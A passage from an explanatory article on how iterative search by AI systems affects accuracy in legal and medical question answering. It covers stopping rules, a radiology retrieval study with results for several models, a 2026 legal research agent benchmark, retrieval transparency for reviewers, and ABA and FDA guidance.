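This could solve the *Ortiz* problem. After the first search finds *Hale*, the model searches for "*Hale v. Morris* overruled", which shares two key words with the sentence "We overrule *Hale*". But the model has to generate that second query itself. Four of the first five passages state that the landlord owes double, so a model that stops searching as soon as it has enough for an answer would not run the second search.

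Taguchi and colleagues measured this kind of early stop in a rival method, Self-Route, which gives the model 5,000 tokens of retrieved text and supplies the full text only if the model responds that this isn't enough to answer. On average, the method supplied 65.8% of the relevant passages when 5,000 tokens of the text were relevant, but only 21.5% when 50,000 were, because the model often answered too soon.

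Zhang and colleagues' selective-reading system has a more demanding stopping rule. It stops only when its check for missing information finds nothing or it reaches a maximum number of steps. The check works only for gaps that the model can detect.

More rounds of searching also carry risks. *DeepER-Med* (2026) warns that an early misreading can shape all later searches. In the Minecraft test, extra searches also made models less likely to report that the answer wasn't there.

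### Several rounds in radiology

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) report the broadest medical test of this approach in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*. They gave 25 models 104 multiple-choice questions about radiology cases described in words. Their system reduced each question to its key concepts and researched every answer option separately in Radiopaedia, an online reference work, rephrasing its searches when necessary. It then compiled the evidence for and against each option into a report, which the tested model read before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models and the average for all 25.

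| Model | No sources | One search | Several rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ministral 8B | 47 | 51 | 66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 | 59 | 71 |
| Mistral Large | 72 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76 | 80 | 86 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 82 | 80 | 88 |
| Average of all 25 | 67 | 69 | 75 |

Searching in rounds raised the average by eight percentage points compared with using no sources and by six compared with a single search. Both differences were statistically significant. The test's 104 questions are too few to establish much about individual models. Only Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did significantly better than they had without sources. The largest models, as a group, showed no significant gain.

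A radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for 48 of the 104 questions, by a standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. On those 48, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. Based on the overall figures, it rose only about four points on the other 56, so most of the benefit came from questions where the search had worked well.

Not all of the improvement is due to better retrieval. GPT-4o mini wrote the reports, so a weak model also benefited from a stronger model's interpretation of the evidence. The system also had the possible answers and could look up each one, whereas a doctor with a puzzling scan has no such list. It was slower too, taking an average of 324 seconds per question, up from 54.

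The researchers also tested whether the reports helped a person. A radiologist with seven years of experience answered 53 of the 104 questions correctly (51%) without aids and 71 (68%) with the reports. On a second set of 65 exam questions, the score rose from 74% to 85%, but that increase could be due to chance. The retrieved text evidently helped an expert as well as the models, though the test included only one radiologist, who answered the same questions twice and was probably more familiar with them the second time.

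### Search agents in 2026

A search agent decides for itself what to look up, which tool to use and when to stop. The hardest legal test of such agents so far is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues at Vals AI, 2026). Practicing lawyers wrote 413 questions about US law, and 13 models released between February and June 2026 answered them by searching the web and a database of court decisions. An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the lawyers' list and all its citations checked out.

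Claude Opus 4.8 did best but passed on only 42.9% of the questions. It earned 85.4% of the available points, so many of its failed answers were nearly complete. Without tools, it passed on 8.7%, so searching was essential but far from sufficient. Questions that required reconciling several authorities had an average pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest.

Models that searched more didn't consistently get better results. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed on 15.5% of questions. The agents had three hours per question, but 95% of runs ended within about 50 minutes, usually because the agent considered the work finished. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the test and may well do better.

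Smaller systems that search repeatedly show large gains over a single search. In *Legal-R1* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model trained to search in several rounds beat the strongest retrieval-augmented competitor by 14.7 points on two sets of legal tasks. In medicine, *DEEPMED Search* (2026) reports accuracy about 9% higher than ordinary retrieval on PubMedQA. Both systems combine repeated searching with other changes, such as extra training or checks by additional models, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of the extra rounds.

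The myeloma study separates the effects better. On the Munich records, repeated searches beat a single search by about four percentage points. That advantage disappeared when Moll and colleagues tested the same systems on 89 questions about American patients, where repeated searches scored 77.9% and a single search 79.2%. The more elaborate agent still led with 84.9%. In Munich, its lead over the filled context window was one point on simple lookups and 9.4 points on questions that required applying clinical criteria to several documents.

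That agent wrote explicit stopping conditions into its plan, but its advantage came mainly from the written instructions for each type of question. This suggests making the stopping rule specific to the field. A legal agent could be required to check how later courts have treated every decision it cites and to open every section that a statute refers to. A medical agent could be required to look for contraindications and dose adjustments before it answers. These checks would have found *Ortiz*, section 12 and the apixaban rule, provided the sources were in the collection.

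### What a reviewer can't see

Most tools leave the final check to a lawyer or doctor, who sees the answer and the passages it cites. A careful reader can find a misquoted statute this way, but not an amendment that never reached the model. Software could display more about the selection itself:

| What the software displays | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The collections searched and the date of their last update | The newest amendment isn't in the index |
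| The filters applied | The search excluded the version in force in 2019 |
| The number of passages found and the number given to the model | A k of 5 has survived from an older model |
| The passages just below the cutoff | The four-year amendment ranked sixth |
| A warning wherever the software cut a text | The dose for kidney disease came after the cut |

The system already has most of this information, so displaying it should take little extra work. The reader's time is the bigger constraint. A list of five near misses would show the amendment in sixth place but not *Ortiz* in 23rd, and few people would read 20 extra passages for every question.

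Jenkins and Cardei's method displays passages more selectively. For each claim, it returns one set of passages that support it and another that contradict it. One of their examples is the claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain day. Two versions of a Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627, and the reader would see both. For the claim that the landlord owes double, the contradicting set should include *Ortiz*, if the search has found it and the scoring model detects the conflict.

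There is little direct evidence that any of these displays helps. Jenkins and Cardei measured which passages their method returned, not whether reviewers made better decisions with them. The radiologist's improvement shows that an expert can benefit from well-chosen evidence, but the experiment didn't test whether showing near misses or warnings helps someone notice a gap. People might also learn to ignore frequent warnings.

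### What official guidance asks

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies existing professional duties to generative AI. It says lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's abilities and limits, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, they must review the output and correct errors, which expressly include a failure to cite controlling authority. So to meet this duty, the lawyer in the *Hale* example would need to look the case up in a citator, as well as confirm that it exists and matches the model's description.

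The opinion also says that a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts may not have to read them all if the tool's summaries were accurate in an earlier test on a smaller set. That test involves reading the full contracts, so it can reveal omissions that checking citations would not. It is less reassuring if the later contracts are longer or of a different type, for the same reason that a conformal threshold becomes less reliable when the questions change. The opinion is advisory, and state bars and courts set the binding rules.

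Under a 2016 law, software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support recommended describing the software's logic and data in plain language and alerting users to missing or unexpected patient data. A January 2026 revision relaxed the agency's approach to some software that offers a single recommendation, but the law's condition about independent review remains.

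A truncated patient record could reasonably count as missing data under that advice. But neither the FDA nor the bar association asks developers to show the passages that a search ranked below its cutoff. A doctor could therefore open the guideline, read the usual dose of apixaban and still not see the passage with the halved dose for the 82-year-old.
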